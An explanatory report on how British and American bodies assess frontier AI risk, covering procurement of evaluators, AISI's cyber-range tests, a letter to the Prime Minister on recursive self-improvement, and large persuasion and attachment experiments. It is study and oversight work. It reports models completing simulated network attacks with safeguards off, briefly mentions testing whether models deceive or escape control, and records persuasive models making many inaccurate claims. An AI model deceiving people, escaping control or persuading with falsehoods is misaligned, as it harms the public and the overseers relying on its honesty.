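AISI has hired RAND's European arm to provide methods for identifying and monitoring the risks that arise as advanced AI systems enter critical national infrastructure. The contract was worth £348,959 and ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026, according to the British government's procurement site (Contracts Finder, 2026). The methods were intended for government departments, key regulators and other organisations that have to prepare for these risks.

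Bidding closed on 5 December 2025, RAND Europe won the contract two weeks later, and work could begin a month after the deadline. AISI's parent department used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of suppliers that have already qualified to bid, which avoids much of the delay of an ordinary tender.

A monitoring method suits AI better than a single long forecast because its users can repeat it as models improve. But regulators would need a steady supply of information about which operators use AI, what they let it control and what has gone wrong, and the American agencies had found such information hard to get. Six months is enough time to design a monitoring system but not to learn whether it gives useful warnings. Regulators would have to run it for years to find out, and the contract notice does not specify who would pay for that.

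There is no public record of results from the contract, or of a regulator using the methods. The notice dates from January, before RAND Europe could have finished the work, and lists no requirement to publish. Some findings may be too sensitive to release, since details of a power grid's weaknesses would help an attacker. But publishing the general method would be less risky and would let outsiders check it.

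### The National Academies on AI and biology

Biden's order also led to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which the Defense Department requested and paid for. The committee's co-chairs were Lynda Stuart, a former head of the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, and Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan. Three of the Academies' standing groups took part, covering the life sciences, computing, and international security and arms control. The report is a consensus study, which means that the committee members agreed on the findings and independent reviewers examined the text before publication.

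The National Academies gave the committee the fairly narrow task of considering AI tools for biological design and the data used to train them, with particular attention to infections that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. These tools are specialised models for scientists. An uplift study is better suited to the separate question of whether a general-purpose chatbot could help an unskilled person.

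*AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity; Monitoring and Mitigation Will Be Needed* (Fuller, 2025), the Academies' announcement, reports the committee's conclusions on three possible misuses. Existing tools could design toxins, but the harm would probably stay local. They might predict some of the traits that make an existing pathogen more dangerous, though poor data and the complexity of biology limited them. No existing tool could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so. In every case, someone would still have to turn the design into a physical substance or organism, which the committee considered a significant barrier.

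The committee recommended that federal agencies watch for new datasets and capabilities that would change these conclusions. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, contrasts this with blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Under an if-then approach, officials decide in advance which developments would call for a response. The committee also wanted the government to keep investing in AI for biology, which can help detect outbreaks and develop treatments faster. A committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as others had suggested.

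The committee's flat statement about new viruses soon needed qualification. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design complete virus genomes, some of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the scientists started from a well-known natural virus, so the experiment does not show that AI can design a new human pathogen.

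The barrier of physical production has held up better. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for legislators, still stresses that people must make and test an AI-generated design before they know whether it works. But it also cites a warning from the standards agency NIST that the tools DNA manufacturers currently use to screen orders might fail to detect some dangerous sequences designed by AI. Harvard's Belfer Center adds that not all private suppliers are bound to screen orders, and that AI can reduce the expertise, time and cost of making a biological weapon. The strength of the production barrier therefore depends partly on government policy.

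### Agreement, speed and money

The Academies' process avoids some weaknesses of Gladstone's interviews. Readers know who sat on the committee and can follow its evidence, and no single alarmed or complacent member can decide the outcome. But experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, demonstrated a repeatable way for RAND to assess how new technology affects the ability to develop biological weapons, and suggested that later research draw on a wider range of experts.

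Consensus can also hide disagreement that a government would want to know about. If most committee members think a catastrophe is almost impossible and two think it has a one in ten chance, officials may learn very little from a sentence that every member can sign. To show the disagreement, a committee could publish each member's estimate next to the agreed text.

A harder problem is that the field moves faster than the assessments. The Academies' study appeared in March 2025, more than 16 months after Biden's order, and the experiment with bacterial viruses followed six months later. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) records that the Virginia commentator, who was reviewing the study chapter by chapter, returned in February 2026 from a break of about two months to "lots of interesting developments". The if-then recommendation should stay useful longer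 than the committee's conclusions about particular tools, because it tells officials what to look for and does not depend on a date, but it only helps if an agency monitors for those signs.

The funding of these bodies creates milder conflicts of interest than a developer has when assessing its own model. The Defense Department paid for a study that advised it and other departments to keep investing in biological research and data. Scientists are not the most neutral judges of whether science needs more money, though the advice may well be good. There is no evidence that the department influenced the findings.

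RAND can also choose some of its own subjects. Its centre on the geopolitics of AGI has used RAND's operating income and gifts from supporters to fund research, including a table-top exercise. This lets researchers study possibilities that no government department has asked about, but it makes them partly dependent on donors, who may have strong views on AI.

There is no documented link between the Academies' study and a later federal rule or spending decision. The National Academies designed the study to work alongside their 2018 framework for comparing the risks of synthetic biology, so an agency could still apply the two together whenever a new tool appears.

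## Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and the contracts of the AI Security Institute

Unlike RAND and the National Academies, which assessed AI without running new experiments on AI models, Britain set out to test the models directly. In June 2023 several large AI companies promised the government early access to their models, but the government had hardly anyone who could use it. The new Frontier AI Taskforce therefore brought in outside organisations while it hired its own researchers. Its successor, AISI, runs tests itself and still contracts out some of the work.

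### The first partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced its first partners in September 2023, eight weeks before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. ARC Evals was to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" for the Taskforce, with help from RAND and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control.

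Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity consultancy, was to study how frontier models could affect hacking. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern technology, lent the Taskforce its two founders to design tests of AI's social effects. The main job of the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, was to connect the Taskforce with other scientists before the summit.

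The Taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October 2023 and 22 by early 2024. The table groups the first 11 by what they offered.

| Kind of partner | Organisations | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Testers of model behaviour | ARC Evals, Apollo Research, Redwood Research | Ways to test whether a model might deceive people or escape their control |
| Specialists in particular dangers | Trail of Bits, Gryphon Scientific, RAND | Knowledge of hacking and of biological and other security threats |
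| Commercial AI firms | Advai, Faculty | Engineers who build AI systems and look for their weaknesses |
| Researchers on social effects | Collective Intelligence Project | Staff on loan to design social evaluations |
| Builders of tools and networks | OpenMined, Center for AI Safety | Software for sharing access to models and data; links to other scientists |

The Taskforce's two progress reports describe what most of these partners were supposed to do, but not what each one delivered. The first public results, shown at the summit, were ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The Taskforce hoped they would raise awareness of the risks. A demonstration can do that by showing that something is possible, but officials also need to know how often it happens and how much skill it takes.

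Several people who worked with the Taskforce or its partners had ties to OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, had led a research team at OpenAI and later co-founded the organisation that ran ARC Evals, one of the partners. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work for the Taskforce, had led the safety evaluation of an OpenAI programming model. The Taskforce also recruited Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Few people outside the developers had tested frontier models in 2023, so the Taskforce could hardly have avoided such ties. But neither of its progress reports discusses Christiano's link to a partner.

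The Taskforce hired quickly even though it admitted that it could not match company salaries. Its researchers' combined experience of frontier AI tripled to 150 years in the seven weeks between the two reports. As its team grew, it needed partners less for general AI expertise and could buy more specific things from them.

### Contracts, direct awards and grants

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs its contracts. In 2024 it paid Faculty £298,630 for work on attacks against AI models and the safeguards meant to stop them. In July 2025, Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research non-profit, agreed to help AISI study models' ability to hack and to act on their own. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the official award notice, values the contract at £5 million. That was twice the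 initial estimate, and the notice gives no reason for the increase.

DSIT invited bids for the Rethink Priorities contract through an existing government purchasing system for AI suppliers, rather than publishing a call open to any qualified organisation. It used the same kind of system for AISI's later contract with RAND Europe. The notice for the Rethink Priorities contract therefore classes it as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition", although DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. The number of bids is good evidence that outside assessors had become easier to find since 2023, though a university group that had never registered as a government supplier might have missed the opportunity.

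DSIT gave 70% of the marks to quality, 20% to price and 10% to social value, which means wider public benefits such as training or local jobs. Suppose one supplier scores 90 out of 100 for quality but charges twice as much as a rival that scores 70. If the cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and the more expensive one 50, and both get 60 for social value, the better supplier wins by 79 points to 75. Favouring quality makes sense because ministers could wrongly conclude from a cheap but poor test that a dangerous model is safe. It also requires officials who can tell a good test from a bad one, and AISI's researchers are better placed to do that than a department without technical staff.

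In October 2025, DSIT hired SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, to review AISI's methods of assessing risk. It used a direct award, in which the government chooses one supplier without inviting others to compete. *Justification* (2025), DSIT's notice of the award, lists a price of £63,542.92 and a single tender. DSIT's stated reason for the direct award was an "absence of competition for technical reasons". That may well be true, since few organisations specialise in AI risk assessment, but DSIT could not be certain without asking for other bids.

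AISI's judgements of developers' models reach ministers, so it was sensible to pay for a review of how it gets from test results to claims about risk. The review cost little more than 1% of the Rethink Priorities contract. But AISI's parent department chose and paid the reviewer, and a small organisation that hopes for more government work has some reason to go easy on AISI. Publishing the review would help outsiders judge whether the reviewer did so, but the notice describes the work in a single line and does not mention publication. Even if a private review improved AISI's methods, it would not give Parliament and the public any new reason to trust them.

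Grants suit work that officials cannot specify in advance. Through its Challenge Fund, AISI gives grants to researchers who propose their own projects on unsolved problems in AI security. Unlike contractors, who have to deliver what AISI ordered, grant-holders might produce a method that nobody at AISI had thought of, or a paper that AISI never uses. AISI has also set up a £2.3 million fund for sourcing evaluations from outside, which lets it draw on many specialists without employing them permanently.

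The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because of the secrecy involved. That seems to conflict with a £5 million contract for cyber research, but dividing the work could reconcile them. A contractor can write tests of ordinary hacking skills without knowing any secrets, while AISI and the intelligence services decide which of those skills real attackers lack. Other jobs need no secrets at all, such as finding volunteers for experiments, which AISI pays the company Prolific to do.

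### How a capability evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they might do it and where an AI model could help. For example, a criminal gang might want to break into companies' networks and demand a ransom, but have no expert hackers. The evaluators need to know which skills the gang lacks. If it can already hire someone with a skill cheaply, a model with the same skill adds little to the danger.

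The evaluators then write tasks that require the missing skills. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system. Software can mark these instantly, so a team can run hundreds, but each covers only a fragment of an attack. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the solver has to carry out a whole attack. Ranges are more realistic but take a lot of work to build, so evaluators have far fewer of them. Evaluators also have to keep the tasks private, because a developer might otherwise train a model on the answers, even by accident.

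Evaluators need a human baseline to interpret a model's score, so they ask people of known ability to attempt the same tasks and record how many they solve and how long they take. A model that solves 65% of the tasks would be of little use to a criminal gang if novices solve 60%, but it could replace someone the gang could not afford to hire if experienced professionals solve 60%. Expert baselines often rest on a small number of people because professionals are expensive and few can spare several days for a test.

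The evaluators also have to get the best performance they can from the model. AISI researches how to do this, as well as how to measure accurately. Evaluators may give the model software tools, more time, several attempts or extra training, and they may ask the developer to turn off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, the model might score poorly only because the evaluators used it badly. A determined attacker could spend months finding better ways to use it, while the evaluators may have only a few weeks.

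Suppose a model solves 26 of 40 tasks, a score of 65%. On another 40 tasks of the same kind, it might have scored higher or lower by chance. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 40), or about 7.5 percentage points. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the score, or roughly between 50% and 80%. A rival model that scored 55% on a similar set might be just as good.

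The evaluators would need four times as many tasks, or 160, to halve the standard error. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If ten of them depend on the same trick, a model will probably solve all ten or none, so the ten tasks provide little more information than one. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

The last step is to interpret the score. Even a perfectly measured score of 65% only describes how the model did on the test tasks, while ministers want to know how much harm it could cause. To estimate that, someone has to judge things the test doesn't measure: how closely the tasks resemble real attacks, how many people would try, whether the safeguards would stop them and how well the victims would defend themselves. A high score leaves most of these questions open. A very low score is easier to interpret if the evaluators made the tasks simpler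 than a real attack and gave the model every advantage, because a model that fails under those conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones.

### From short tasks to simulated networks

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 compiled the results of two years of such tests. The models AISI tested completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete some tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

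By spring 2026 the best models solved most of the expert tasks. The AI news site gentic.news reported AISI's scores for three models: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. The gap of almost three points between the top two could be chance unless AISI used far more than a few hundred tasks. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is much more likely to be real. A test becomes less useful for comparing models once they solve most of it, and AISI turned increasingly to cyber ranges.

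Its first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with weak defences, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. A second, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps British organisations protect their computers. AISI published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The table shows how often each model completed a range.

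| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
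| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* treats the newer Mythos version's result as a breakthrough. The newer version was the first model to complete the Cooling Tower range. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of progress, because two equally good models would often differ by that much over ten runs each.

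The Zero Energy results are much harder to attribute to luck. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger security than The Last Ones and that its builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models found routes that AISI had not planned, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an equipment fault stopped its twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours, according to the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

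After 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is probably higher than 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for this result, which can't be right because a thirteenth run might fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which suggests that the network was not simply easy.

However, all these runs took place on one simulated network. They show that the Astra models can reliably beat Zero Energy, but not what share of real companies they could break into. Officials would have learned more about that from one run on each of twelve different networks, but at a far higher cost. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, and the results show what might happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. But they overstate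 what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

AISI built the range and ran the tests, the NCSC advised, and OpenAI developed the models. Turning off a closed model's safeguards normally requires its developer's cooperation, so the test also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy in future, but it has no general legal power to demand access, and in 2026 developers refused it access to some models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If AISI firmly criticises a developer, it could lose the access it needs to gather evidence.

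### How the findings reach ministers

The Zero Energy results led almost at once to official, non-binding advice. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by Peter Haigh, warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The NCSC could respond quickly because AISI had consulted it while building the ranges, but this also means its reaction is not a fully independent second opinion.

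On 29 November, two days before AISI published those results, its directors wrote to the Prime Minister about a different danger. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

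The directors' main conclusion was that AI might improve faster than people learn to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow. They wrote that they believed this but "remain highly uncertain". They also warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They said there was no reliable evidence that those techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

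These claims need different kinds of support. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, gives the background to the first. AI agents already write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, although people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Outsiders can check much of this by looking at how developers work. The warning about safety techniques is about a lack of evidence, so a critic could answer it by providing that evidence.

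The main conclusion is a forecast, and no capability evaluation could establish it. The Zero Energy runs measured what two models could do to a network in late 2026, not how quickly AI will speed up research or whether people will learn to control the resulting systems. AISI acknowledges in the primer that progress could slow down as well as speed up. AISI was set up to test models, but it relied on expert judgement for its most important claim, much as Gladstone had. Its directors had an advantage over Gladstone's anonymous interviewees because they signed their names and could draw on three years of testing. But they gave no probability, so it will be hard to judge the forecast later.

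On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), those words are Burnham's own comment on the passage he had just read, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed them to the letter. In a statement the same day, Burnham said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Each retelling made the directors' doubts harder to see, although Burnham had read their words "highly uncertain" aloud and published the letter that afternoon.

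The government announced several measures alongside it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four principles:

- People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.
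- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government also cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

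The letter cannot have caused all of this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and the Budget money was already in place. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter. A committee of MPs had published many of the same principles two weeks earlier, according to Byrne, one of its members. Cyberattacks had also become a pressing political problem. One attack, probably carried out with the help of AI, had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

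The letter most likely affected how strongly Burnham spoke and when. He told the committee that AISI had partly prompted his intervention, along with conversations with developers and other leaders, and he called AISI "a global asset". A prime minister can use a warning from a government institute more easily than one from an AI company or a paid contractor. That makes AISI influential, but it gives ministers a reason to ask for a letter when they already have an announcement planned. There is no evidence that this happened here, although the government would have needed more than a day to prepare the measures.

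Byrne asked whether developers would accept the new principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about it. Burnham replied that people inside the companies had told him intervention was needed. For now, he has asked developers to be open and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, which they can decline.

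## Experiments on large numbers of people for the AI Security Institute

AISI could measure hacking ability without involving the public, by testing whether a model could get into a simulated network. Other risks depend on what people do with a model, or on how it changes them. A chatbot's advice on laboratory work adds to the danger only if it lets someone do work they could not do before. Nobody can tell just by reading a chatbot's political arguments whether they would change a voter's mind. AISI therefore runs experiments on thousands of volunteers recruited through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research.

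### The contract with Prolific

In August 2025 DSIT signed a contract worth up to £5 million with Prolific on AISI's behalf. Find a Tender (2025), the government's site for larger contracts, lists about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 participants for around four hours. It also lists 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. Most of these would have about 1,000 participants, though the number could range from 400 to 25,000, and the tasks would take 10 to 90 minutes.

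The budget is generous for studies of that size. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of them from AISI, paid participants about £12 an hour in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). At that rate, participants in all 20 uplift studies would earn less than £200,000. Forty effects studies, each with 1,000 people working for the full 90 minutes, would add £720,000. The rest of the budget could pay for some very large studies, repeated sessions, Prolific's fee, or people with scarce skills who expect more than £12 an hour.

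DSIT chose between two bidders on price alone, whereas quality counted most in the Rethink Priorities contract. Choosing on price makes more sense for recruiting volunteers than for designing tests, but careless participants can still spoil a well-designed experiment.

Contracts Finder (2024) records that DSIT gave Prolific £220,000 for one uplift study in January 2024 without a competition. A year later DSIT signed a £1 million contract with the company, then raised it to £1.4 million because, according to Find Tender's *Platform and Recruitment Support* (2025), it could not move studies to another supplier halfway through. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025) set Prolific's fee on that contract as a percentage of participants' pay, so the company earned more from larger studies. AISI knew the participants only by strings of letters and numbers.

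### Random assignment and the size of a study

In most of these experiments, a computer randomly assigns each person to a group. One group uses the AI model in the way that worries the researchers, while a control group either doesn't use it or uses it for something harmless. If people chose their own group, the most motivated people might choose AI and do better for reasons unrelated to it. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and researchers can calculate how large those are likely to be. In an uplift study, the control group should still have the internet, because almost any model would look dangerous compared with no help.

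Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. They usually count a difference as detected if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Meeting both conventions requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the groups (1.96 to pass the 5% test, plus 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time).

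When the outcome is an average score, the standard error is s√(2/n), where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are, and n is the number of people in each group. Suppose a study splits 1,000 people into two groups of 500, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point attitude scale. The standard error is 25 × √(2/500), or about 1.6 points, so the study reliably detects a shift of about 4.4 points.

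When the outcome is success or failure, the standard error is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates. The table applies these formulas to the sizes in the Prolific contract.

| Study | People per group | Assumption | Smallest rise it reliably detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study of 200 people | 100 | 30% succeed without AI | About 19 percentage points |
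| Effects study of 1,000 people | 500 | Spread of 25 points on a 100-point scale | About 4.4 points |
| Effects study of 25,000 people | 12,500 | Spread of 25 points on a 100-point scale | About 0.9 points |

An uplift study of average size would therefore miss a rise from 30% to 40% about two-thirds of the time, so a finding of "no significant effect" does not show that the model gives no help.

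Researchers can improve on these figures by measuring attitudes both before and after the experiment, which removes much of the spread. But they need more people if they compare several groups or outcomes. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) wanted 90% power in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial of AI relationship advice, and corrected for testing many outcomes at once. They calculated that they needed 380 people in each of three groups to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to 7.5 points on the scale above. Under the looser conventions, groups of that size would detect about 5 points. They planned to include 1,140 people, but 992 took part.

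### Uplift studies

DSIT has also paid suppliers to run uplift studies, as well as to find volunteers. Intelapp's *Human Uplift Studies*, a copy of an official notice from August 2024, describes a £210,281 randomised trial in which people with different amounts of biology training were to do a laboratory task with help from an AI model. Contracts Finder (2025) records a further £692,955 for a series of uplift studies between January and October 2025. AISI uses only peaceful applications of biology in this research, according to Stotles' *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, a copy of another tender. This is safer, but AISI then has to judge how well success at a harmless task predicts success at making a weapon.

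The published results in biology differ between planning experiments and carrying them out. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that novices with AI models were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a workable plan for a difficult experiment. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series.

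Active Site's result is less reassuring than it looks. The groups were so small that the trial could reliably detect only a rise to roughly 22% or more, so AI could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain those differences too. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

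Uplift studies need to measure performance directly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The evaluator METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they used the AI tools of the time. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster.

### The persuasion experiments

AISI's largest published experiments on people concern political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025 for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. The researchers came from AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT.

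Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, talked to an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, such as housing, immigration and health care. They told each model to argue for a set position, using one of eight strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to exchange only two rounds of messages to be paid, but they averaged seven rounds, or nine minutes.

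The average AI conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with the control group, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the shifts were 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among those who had disagreed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written.

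The researchers then compared possible reasons for the effect, particularly post-training, which is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. The table shows how each change affected persuasion and accuracy.

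| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if their post-training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| A second model to pick the most persuasive reply, with open models | +2.3 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
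| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate instead of 78% |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 points | No figure given |

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given that many people fear AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many claims that sounded factual. Software extracted 466,769 of these claims, checked them against the web and rated 81% as accurate, but in the most persuasive conversations almost 30% were inaccurate. On a sample of messages, the software's ratings closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers.

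Across the whole study, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making a great many claims may become less accurate because it runs out of reliable ones.

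### AI against human persuaders

A shift of nine points is hard to interpret without a human comparison. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points, and beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9.

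The researchers gave 43 of the debaters two long coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. But the AI lost its whole advantage when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. AI models normally wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with 54 for a debater. This fits the earlier finding that volume matters most. It also suggests that AI's lead might shrink in a face-to-face debate, where nobody can deliver 300 words in an instant, but the researchers tested only text.

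### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change what people do, and not just their opinions. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

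The models that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Filling a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. AI mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support a petition, while the signatures it gained came mainly from people who did.

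The researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may seriously mislead anyone interested in behaviour. They have a good case, but they looked for a correlation between attitudes and actions across only 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment and eight strategies in the other. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

AI also clearly outperformed the canvassers at raising money. Participants in that contest could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are both small commitments, though, and people might resist more if an AI model asked for a large donation or their vote.

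### Attachment and advice

Researchers need more than one conversation to learn whether people become attached to a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), AISI and university researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, by directly adjusting the model's internal activity.

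At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in the future. They did not improve people's emotional or social health. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and typical models released in 2025 were about as warm.

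Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show signs of dependency. They mean that the person's survey answers show them wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which is not a medical diagnosis. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and a month later the warm versions had made no clear difference to their wish for AI companionship. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that repeated use changed how people saw the AI more than personalisation did. A short experiment could miss such effects.

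In another AISI study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with almost 60% of the control group. The effect of discussing a problem was therefore about 16 points, based on people's own accounts. The study found no lasting difference in well-being between the groups.

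### From the experiment to society

The persuasion experiments probably overstate the effect of a single conversation in ordinary life, while the attachment trials may understate the harm to the heaviest users.

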